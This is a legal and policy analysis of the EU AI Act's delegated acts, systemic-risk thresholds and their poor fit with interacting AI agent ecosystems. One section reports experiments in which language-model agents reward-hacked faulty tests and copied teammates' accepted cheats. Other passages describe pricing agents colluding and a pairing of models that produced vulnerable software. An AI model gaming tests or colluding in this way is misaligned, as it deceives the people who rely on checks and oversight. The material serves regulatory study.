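# Extending the EU AI Act to agent ecosystems through delegated acts, guidelines and review clauses

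## What the AI Act regulates and why interacting agents fit it badly

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages over several years. It binds companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the Union, and those elsewhere whose AI systems produce output used there. The European Commission, the Union's executive body, enforces part of the Act, and national authorities enforce the rest. The Commission can also adjust the Act in several ways without a new law from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and it must review the Act at fixed dates.

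These powers matter more now that companies use AI agents widely. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a general-purpose model, that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, for example by calling software tools. Agents write code, make purchases and send messages, increasingly to other agents. Some of the resulting risks come from many agents interacting and can't be found by examining any one agent. The Act's obligations, however, apply to single systems and single models. How far the Commission can extend these obligations depends first on what they are and who bears them.

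### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The European Commission explains in its published answers on the Act that a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose model, and Claude Code, the programming agent that runs on it, is a system.

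The provider is the party that develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses a system under its authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so someone whose agent books the family holiday has no deployer's duties.

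The Act's duties for AI systems depend on the risk. Article 5 bans some practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, extended the ban to systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs a third-party safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.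 These duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, cover a wider range of systems. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and synthetic content must carry a machine-readable mark. Systems outside all of these groups face almost no obligations under the Act. The Commission estimated when preparing its original proposal that such systems would make up 85% of AI systems.

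General-purpose models have their own chapter. Their providers must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

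Two definitions determine who falls into that last group. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the line of companies from the model's developer to the final user. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

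### Where a single agent fits

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act Service Desk website, the European Commission says that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions in Articles 3(1) and 3(63) are "sufficient to cover" them. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. But it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and leaves open whether it will develop further strategies. For now the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, is monitoring developments and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

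Legal scholars mostly accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) shares this view but finds it difficult to decide which agents are high-risk. That status depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which the provider states, and it is hard to fix in advance the purpose of an agent that can do almost any office task. Nannini and Smith (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, go further, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but an agent that has already placed an order or moved money may have no safe state to return to.

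Better technical standards or clearer guidance could plausibly solve a good part of these problems, because each involves a system and a provider that the guidance can address. The Commission's answer mentions arrangements of several agents only in passing, as one meaning of the loose term "agentic AI", and gives no rule for agents that belong to different companies.

### What can go wrong when agents interact

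An agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents, run by several parties, that interact with one another and with shared services. Infrastructure for such ecosystems already exists. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, cites Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which are shared technical rules that let agents from different makers exchange messages and use outside tools. An ecosystem risk is one that comes from the interaction of many agents. Despite the similar name, it is a different concept from the Act's "systemic risk", and much of the legal difficulty comes from that difference.

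In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures by the agents' goals and what their owners want from them. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and cause damage. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. They list seven factors that can produce any of these failures, including network effects (a small change in the connections between agents can transform the group's behaviour) and emergent agency (harmless parts combine into something with new goals or capabilities). They also argue that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough, because well-behaved agents can still produce a disaster when their owners' interests clash.

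Some of this has already happened with much simpler software. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms began to react to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, one sell order set off chain reactions among automated trading systems and briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value, although Nugteren notes that no individual system malfunctioned. The evidence for conflict comes from simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a supply of clean water. Their interactions made them use up the resource faster, until the system collapsed.

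The market cases show that the mechanism is real and can be expensive, but they involve narrow algorithms and provide little evidence of how agents built on current language models behave in groups. The best evidence on that so far comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round in which it took part). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could therefore fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer it expected.

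Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) still cheated.

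In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

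Several limits affect how much a regulator can infer from these results. The tasks were all programming problems with a planted flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All the network agents ran on one OpenAI model under one experimenter, so the networks reproduce the interaction in an ecosystem but not its many owners. The cheating also did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 network agents followed the rule. Taken alone, the comparison of 44% with 2% is a correlation inside a network. The smaller experiments, in which Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time, provide firmer causal support.

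The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is the best reason to think that training each model carefully could contain the problem. But a model's resistance may depend on the setting, since Vaid also cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more readily than an OpenAI one. Despite all these qualifications, one model, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating, behaved in nearly opposite ways alone (7%) and in company (94%). Testing the model alone would have missed its behaviour in company.

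### Three mismatches with the Act

**A population of agents has no provider.** Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent, a supplier's sales agent and a bank's payment agent together cause harm. Each agent has a provider and a deployer, but nobody developed the combination or placed it on the market, so nobody has the duties that the Act would impose if the three were one product.

Some provisions of the Act do address interactions between AI systems. Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and providers of high-risk systems must estimate the risks of such misuse. Article 72(2) also requires them to analyse interactions with other systems after sale. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks the provider can reasonably mitigate through its own system's design or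 through technical information. As Nugteren observes, each provider sees its own portion of the interaction, and there is no mechanism for pooling what they find.

It would also be hard to work out afterwards who did what. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, an advanced AI system that searched the records of failed multi-agent tasks identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and stayed unsure about 15 to 30% of them. The study allowed full access to the logs, which rival companies will not normally give each other. Hammond and colleagues see a similar problem in liability law, where it may be unclear how to divide responsibility for a joint harm even when it is clear who is responsible for each agent.

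Supervision also depends on ownership. Under recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, with some exceptions. If a start-up builds its agent on another company's model, normally the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. An ecosystem usually contains both arrangements, plus private individuals who do not count as deployers.

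The mismatch is much smaller when one company runs all the agents. Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would treat linked agents that together serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, which can have a provider. The hard case arises when control is split and the agents share no common purpose.

**The risk may not be "specific to" a model's capabilities.** The extra duties for the most powerful models concern systemic risk, and the Act's definition ties that risk to high-impact capabilities. Ecosystem risk often has another source. The algorithms in the Flash Crash and the German fuel market were not general-purpose models and had no high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense. The spread of cheating also does not seem to require a frontier model. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat raised cheating in two small open models with about eight billion parameters each, and a single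 accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in OpenAI's older gpt-4.1.

The definition also fits interacting agents poorly because it describes harm as spreading down the value chain, as when a flaw in a model passes from its developer to everyone who builds on the model. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread from one agent to its neighbours.

A reasonable reply is that a tendency to collude, or to copy a neighbour's cheating, is still a property of a model, and its provider can test for it. The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document of July 2025, takes this approach. According to Nugteren, it lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers should evaluate, and says they should use safety techniques for ecosystems of agents. On this reading, "specific to" would cover any risk that a frontier model's abilities make possible or much worse.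 That seems defensible for an attack that only very capable agents could coordinate, but strained for a pricing spiral among mediocre ones. The approach also has a practical gap, because the code acknowledges risks that arise only between agents but, as Gardhouse and Oueslati point out, gives no guidance on what mitigating them would require or whether model providers are responsible for doing so.

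**Many small models can together do what no single one can.** The compute threshold applies to the training of one model, and high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. Neither measure is totalled across models, so if a thousand agents ran on a thousand modest models, each model would still fall below both.

Hammond and colleagues describe how models could be more dangerous together than separately. Someone could split a cyberattack, or the synthesis of a dangerous chemical, into steps that each look innocent and give each step to a different model. There is some experimental support for this. As Nugteren reports, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined Claude 3 Opus with the open model Llama 2 70B. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone.

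This result is narrower than the general claim. Claude 3 Opus was among the strongest models of its day, so the experiment paired a strong model with a weaker one rather than combining many small ones. The paper is also about adversaries who combine models on purpose, so it is evidence about misuse more than about agents that drift into harm unprompted. Hammond and colleagues address that second case, calling the idea that dangerous capabilities could emerge from large numbers of simple systems more speculative and current understanding rudimentary. This is therefore the least proven of the three mismatches empirically, but the legal gap is clear because the Act has no measure of combined capability.

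### The instruments for changing the Act

In general, only Parliament and the Council can amend the Act, through the ordinary legislative procedure, as they did with the Digital Omnibus. But the Act lets the Commission change certain non-essential elements by delegated act and settle practical details by implementing act. The Commission can also publish its interpretation of the rules and help companies agree on how to comply. These softer tools are quicker to use, but they cannot create duties that the Act does not already contain.

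| Instrument | Who adopts it | Does it bind? | Example under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative amendment | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Yes | The Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026 |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yes | A new use in the high-risk list, or a new compute threshold |
| Implementing act | The Commission, usually after a vote by a committee of member states | Yes | Detailed arrangements for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision |
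| Guidelines | The Commission | No | Guidance on which systems count as high-risk |
| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it with the AI Office's support, and providers choose whether to sign | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | The code for general-purpose models of July 2025 |

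## What a delegated act can and cannot change

A delegated act is the only instrument the Commission can use to change the text of the AI Act without a new law. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, sets the limits on delegated acts.

Under Article 290, a law may empower the Commission to adopt acts of general application that supplement or amend certain non-essential elements of that law. The law must explicitly state the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Parliament and the Council cannot delegate decisions on the essential elements. Because a delegated act must be of general application, it can set a rule for a category of AI systems but not for one company's agent marketplace.

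### How the Court of Justice draws the line

The Treaty does not define "essential", so the courts have had to. The leading case, C-355/10 Parliament v Council, was about border patrols at sea. The Schengen Borders Code, the Union's law on checks at its external borders, allowed additional surveillance measures that only supplemented the Code's non-essential elements. In April 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the Union's border agency. The rules allowed border guards to stop, board, search and seize ships, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the Union. A second part of the rules covered rescues and where to land the people rescued.

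The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012) held that the legislature cannot delegate provisions that require "political choices falling within the responsibilities of the European Union legislature". Whether a provision requires such choices depends on objective factors that judges can review, taking account of the field concerned. Parliament had asked the Court to annul a decision, and the Court rejected two arguments made in the case: the Council's that the legislature can decide for itself which elements are essential, and the Commission's that it was only adding detail to rules that the legislature had chosen not to spell out.

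The Court gave two reasons why the border rules failed this test. First, writing them meant weighing conflicting interests. Depending on the outcome, a measure such as the use of force could be compulsory, forbidden or subject to authorisation, and the Code contained no rules on the matter. Second, seizing ships and detaining people interferes with fundamental rights so much that the legislature has to be involved. The Court annulled the whole decision, including the rescue rules, which the Council had labelled non-binding guidelines but which operations had to follow in practice. It kept the rules in effect until new ones replaced them. The Commission then proposed a full regulation on 12 April 2013, according to *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law*, a case note on the judgment.

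The border rules came from an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same test to delegated acts under Article 290. The test is fairly vague, because almost any rule involves some political choice. Even a numerical threshold determines who bears the costs of compliance. In practice, the most useful questions from the judgment seem to be whether the basic law already contains the rule in outline and how deeply the new rule affects people's rights.

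A second case, C-286/14 Parliament v Commission (2016), was about the form of a delegated act. A regulation on the Connecting Europe Facility, a Union fund for transport, energy and telecoms networks, let the Commission adopt delegated acts "detailing" the funding priorities for transport. The Commission did this by inserting a new part into an annex of the regulation. The Court annulled the insertion because detailing a law means supplementing it, which is a different power from amending it. The Commission must supplement a law through a separate act that leaves the law's text alone, and it can change or delete non-essential text only if it has the power to amend. The legislature decides which power to grant when it drafts the law.

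The Commission won the third case, C-696/15 P Czech Republic v Commission (2017). Two delegated acts on road transport required each member state to name an independent body to check compliance. The Czech government objected that the underlying directive gave the Commission no power to require this. The Court dismissed the appeal, holding that a delegation must be precise enough for judges to check how the Commission uses it, but that creating this supervisory body was not an essential element. So a delegated act can impose new obligations, even on governments, when they serve a framework already in the law.

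### The fourteen powers

Article 97 of the AI Act lists every power to adopt delegated acts. Twelve of these powers date from the original Act. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), added those in Articles 2(13) and 30(2). The table follows the wording of the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

| Article | What the Commission can alter | Form |
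|---|---|---|
| 2(13), new | Which duties it may limit for high-risk AI in products, where product law protects people equally well | Supplement |
| 6(6) | The conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes high-risk status, by adding or modifying them | Amend |
| 6(7) | The same conditions, by deleting them | Amend |
| 7(1) | The uses on the high-risk list (Annex III), by adding or modifying them within the eight existing areas | Amend |
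| 7(3) | The same list, by removing systems | Amend |
| 11(3) | The contents of the technical documentation for high-risk systems (Annex IV) | Amend |
| 30(2), new | The codes for the types of AI system that an outside assessment body is qualified to assess (Annex XIV) | Amend |
| 43(5) | The two procedures for assessing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements (Annexes VI and VII) | Amend |
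| 43(6) | Which procedure applies, by extending outside assessment to high-risk uses other than biometrics | Amend |
| 47(5) | The contents of the provider's declaration that its system complies (Annex V) | Amend |
| 51(3) | The thresholds for models with systemic risk, and the benchmarks and indicators that go with them | Amend and supplement |
| 52(4) | The criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk (Annex XIII) | Amend |
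| 53(5) | The methods for measuring and calculating figures in model documentation | Supplement |
| 53(6) | The information that model providers must document and pass on (Annexes XI and XII) | Amend |

The Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts under Article 2(13) by a fixed date, and under Articles 6(7) and 51(3) when their conditions are met. The other provisions leave the decision to the Commission.

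Six of the powers, those in Articles 6, 7, 51 and 52, let the Commission move the boundary of an existing category in the Act. Most of the rest concern documentation or the procedure for checking a system, and the power in Article 2(13) can only lighten duties. None lets the Commission write a new rule on how an AI agent must behave. But the documentation powers can have some indirect effect on conduct. If the Commission required providers to describe how a system performs among other companies' agents, they would first have to test it in that setting.

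The distinction from C-286/14 limits the Commission further. Article 53(5) lets it "detail" measurement methods, which is nearly the same wording as in that case, so the methods would have to be in a separate act. More importantly, only three of the fourteen powers allow the Commission to supplement the Act, and each is tied to a narrow subject. The Commission has no general power to fill gaps, so it can't issue free-standing rules on interacting agents.

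### What no power reaches

The Commission cannot use delegated acts to change the Act's definitions in Article 3, its prohibitions in Article 5 or its duties in Article 55, all of which matter a great deal for agents.

Delegated acts can't amend Article 3, which contains the definitions, or Article 5, which lists the banned practices. The Commission therefore can't use them to widen "systemic risk" to cover risks that arise between agents, to create a new role such as "ecosystem operator", or to ban a practice such as the use of pricing agents that learn to collude.

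The Commission can bring more models under the four duties in Article 55 by lowering the compute threshold or revising the designation criteria. It can't add a fifth duty, such as monitoring how agents built on the model interact with agents from elsewhere. It also can't add to the transparency duties in Article 50 or the deployers' duties in Article 26.

Practice so far fits this reading. When the European Parliament and Council wanted a narrower definition of "safety component" and new bans on systems that generate intimate or child abuse material, they used ordinary legislation. The history of Article 3 also supports it. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 defined "AI system", the Act's most basic term, partly by a list of programming techniques in an annex, and would have let the Commission update that list by delegated act. The legislature removed both the list and the power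 from the final Act.

### Could an agent ecosystem become a regulated object?

Here, a regulated object is anything to which the Act attaches duties, such as a system or a model. Could the Commission use a delegated act to make a population of interacting agents a regulated object?

A delegated act could arguably give multi-agent systems their own category without amending Article 3, because the annexes can use terms that Article 3 does not define. Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added, already contains a code (AIH 0401) for systems based on other emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", although the Act does not define agentic AI. The Commission may add codes to this annex in light of technical progress, and could add one for multi-agent systems.

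Article 15(4) of the main text also recognises interaction to some extent, since it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. The Commission could argue that the legislature has already made the political choice that interaction matters, so a delegated act on what providers must document about it only fills in the detail. C-696/15 P would support this argument, because the Court there let the Commission require a whole new supervisory function under a broadly worded power.

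Some ecosystems also have a hub, such as a marketplace where agents find and pay one another. If the hub runs on AI, it is an AI system with a provider. The Commission could then add its use to the high-risk list if that use fell within one of the eight areas and posed a risk comparable to that of the uses already listed.

However, none of these measures would regulate the ecosystem as a whole. A code in Annex XIV affects only which outside bodies may assess a system, and of the uses listed in Annex III, the codes currently cover only biometric ones. A documentation rule requires a provider to document only its own system. Listing the hub would regulate only the hub. The retailer's, supplier's and bank's agents would still have three separate providers, and no one would be responsible for what the agents did together.

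To regulate agent ecosystems through a delegated act, the Commission would have to decide what counts as an ecosystem, who is responsible for it and what they must do. Responsibility could fall on the model developers, the deployers or whoever runs the shared protocols, and each choice would shift large costs from one industry to another. Requiring rival companies to pool their agents' logs would also affect trade secrets and personal data. This looks much like the situation in Case C-355/10, where the Borders Code set the aim of apprehending people who crossed the border illegally but had no rules on what guards could do to a ship. The AI Act similarly mentions interaction between systems without any rules on who is responsible for a population of them.

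Parliament also argued in C-355/10 that the definitions that set a law's scope are essential elements. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not rule on that general claim. Either way, a delegated act cannot change the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act, because no power in Article 97 covers that article.

The case against is much stronger, because the Commission has no power on which to base even a light duty to share information about incidents between agents. The comparison with border guards is imperfect, since seizing a ship intrudes on people's rights far more than a reporting duty does, and the Court might well accept such a light duty as non-essential. The Commission would still need a power to impose it. A delegated act can, however, make an agent's behaviour among other agents relevant to the rules for that one agent or its model.

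Parliament and the Council could add a suitable power by legislation, but they would have to define its objectives, content and scope. They could not simply leave the Commission to decide who is responsible, because judges review what counts as essential. Once the legislature had made the main choices, delegated acts would be useful for keeping the regime up to date, for example by revising a list of covered protocols.

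### From first draft to entry into force

The procedure begins with the Commission consulting experts designated by each member state, as Article 97(4) requires. These experts advise but do not vote, unlike the committees that deal with most implementing acts. Parliament and the Council receive all documents at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The Commission also normally posts the draft online for four weeks of public feedback, under its internal rules rather than Article 97.

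The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. An objection from either institution blocks the act, but neither can amend it.

Under Article 290, Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of member states that support the objection and their share of the Union's population. A group of governments that falls short of this can't block the act in the Council.

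The dates below are for a hypothetical example in which the Commission sends a first draft to experts on 1 February 2027. Article 97 sets only the length of the objection period, so the earlier steps could easily take longer.

| Step | Without extension | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| First draft goes to national experts | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| Public feedback | 1 to 29 March 2027 | 1 to 29 March 2027 |
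| Adoption and notification | 3 May 2027 | 3 May 2027 |
| Objection period ends | 3 August 2027 | 3 November 2027 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 9 August 2027 | 8 November 2027 |
| Entry into force, 20 days after publication | 29 August 2027 | 28 November 2027 |

The whole process takes just under seven months, or just under ten with the extension. That is far quicker than the original AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to adoption, but not clearly quicker than legislation the institutions treat as urgent. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it was in force about eight months later. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for delegated acts, at least when Parliament and the Council already agree on what they want.

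The Court can still annul an act after the objection period ends. Parliament had not opposed the border rules when it had the chance, and the Council argued that Parliament had therefore lost the right to sue. The Court disagreed, holding that political scrutiny does not replace judicial review. Parliament brought that case in July 2010 and won in September 2012, so a delegated act that may exceed the Commission's powers could leave companies unsure of their duties for two years or more. This gives a cautious Commission a reason to stay well within the wording of each power.

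### Revocation, expiry and use so far

Parliament or the Council can also revoke a delegated power at any time, with the same majorities as for an objection. The revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or on a later date set in the decision. Either institution can revoke one power without revoking the others, and delegated acts already in force stay valid.

Even without revocation, the powers have an end date. The twelve original powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, until the start of August 2029. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before that, by about 1 November 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, by about 1 May 2029, a few weeks before the next European elections. The two newer powers run from 27 July 2026 and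 come up for renewal in July 2031.

The delegated powers will probably continue, because they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. If either did, changing the compute threshold or the high-risk list would require a new law.

The Commission does not appear to have used any of the fourteen powers yet. An amending act changes the wording of the law, and Osborne Clarke's copy of the AI Act of 30 July 2026 marks only changes made by the Omnibus. The compute threshold is still 10^25 operations, and the four original conditions for avoiding high-risk status remain. This is good evidence that the Commission adopted no amending act up to about the end of April 2026. An act adopted after that could still have been in its objection period in July, and a supplementing act would not appear in the text at all. The only delegated act under the AI Act with a fixed deadline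 is the one under Article 2(13). The Commission must adopt it by 2 August 2027, and it will limit existing duties rather than extend them.

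## Changing which models count as posing systemic risk

Two of the Commission's delegated powers determine which general-purpose models subject their providers to the Act's heaviest duties. Article 51(3) covers the compute threshold and related benchmarks, and Article 52(4) covers the criteria the Commission uses to designate individual models. Most agents run on a general-purpose model, so a duty on that model's provider can affect every agent built on it, whoever runs the agent. How much this helps with ecosystem risk depends on whether the Commission can classify the right models as posing systemic risk, and on what their providers can then do.

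### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51(1), a model counts as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The second is that the European Commission has decided it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those. The quotations come from the Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as amended up to 27 July 2026.

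Article 51(2) presumes that a model meets the first condition, having high-impact capabilities, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A model below that threshold can still have such capabilities, but someone has to measure them to establish this.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but if it can't substantiate this, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice.

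The Commission can designate a model under the second condition on its own initiative or in response to a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send such an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must include the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and contact details for the model's provider. The Commission is not obliged to designate a model after receiving an alert.

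The panel could use an alert to tell the Commission about a pattern of harm between agents, for example if it found that purchasing agents built on one model tend to fix prices with each other. But each alert has to be about a particular model. If the harm came from agents built on six different models, the panel would have to send six alerts, each explaining why that model's own capabilities or impact justify designation.

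A designation is a decision about one model, so Parliament and the Council cannot veto it, though they can veto a delegated act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### What the compute count leaves out

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (its in-house science service), explain how to estimate training computation from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to correct its errors takes about four more. This gives:

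computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. The formula is rough but good enough for a threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63% of the threshold. It would take nearly 24 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

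Suppose companies then run a million copies of this model as agents. Running the model requires only the forward step, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations. If every copy produces 50 tokens a second, together they perform 7 × 10^18 operations a second, and in a little over ten days they use as much computation as the training run. This doesn't change the model's status, because the threshold is based on the computation used to train a single model.

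Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes a partial exception by including synthetic data generation in the count when its purpose is to improve a model before deployment. A provider that ran thousands of agents to produce training data might therefore have to count that computation towards the next model. Erben and colleagues consider such computation very hard to attribute, since a developer may generate 100 responses and keep only the best one.

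They also exclude from the threshold the computation used when users run a model, even though it can make a small model perform like a larger one. This matters particularly for agents, because a developer can make a model much more capable without any more training computation by giving it tools, memory, more time to reason and other agents to consult.

### Lowering the threshold

The obvious response is to lower the compute threshold. The counts below come from a list of large models kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, and from the forecast in its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The list stops in mid-2025, so the true counts today must be higher.

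| Threshold | Models above it | A model it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 in May 2025 | The 70-billion-parameter model above (6.3 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 (current) | 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more uncertain | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 | About 30 notable models by the start of 2027, in the median forecast | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |

Forecasts of how many models will exceed the current threshold vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and across those dates their uncertainty ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models.

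A threshold of 5 × 10^24 operations would cover the 70-billion-parameter model but not one with eight billion parameters, roughly the size of the two small open models that copied accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments. Training such a model on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the Commission would have to cut the threshold to about a fourteenth of its present level to cover it. Even that threshold would not cover the pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, because they are not general-purpose models.

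The Commission probably can't lower the threshold far enough to cover small models that run in large numbers. Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds in light of technological developments, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The threshold exists to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which by definition match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An eight-billion-parameter model may well be dangerous when many copies interact, but it isn't at the state of the art. If the threshold were low enough to include it, most models above the threshold would be wrongly presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Providers could rebut the presumption one model at a time, or challenge the delegated act itself.

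A modest cut to the threshold is easier to defend. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements as an example of a reason to change it, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations matched the most capable models, the Commission would have good grounds to lower the threshold enough to include it. This would usefully cover efficient frontier models, but it would not address large numbers of ordinary ones.

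### The pressure to raise it

Most of the pressure is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and could leave the AI Office with more models than it can assess. They estimate that training a model at the current threshold costs only about $7 million. They would use the new threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review it twice a year.

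The study's argument is consistent with its finding that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If it kept growing fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations that fitted the frontier in late 2023 would need to be 64 times higher by late 2026, or 6.4 × 10^26. By Epoch AI's median forecast, even a threshold of 10^26 would already cover more models than the 10 to 20 envisaged in the study.

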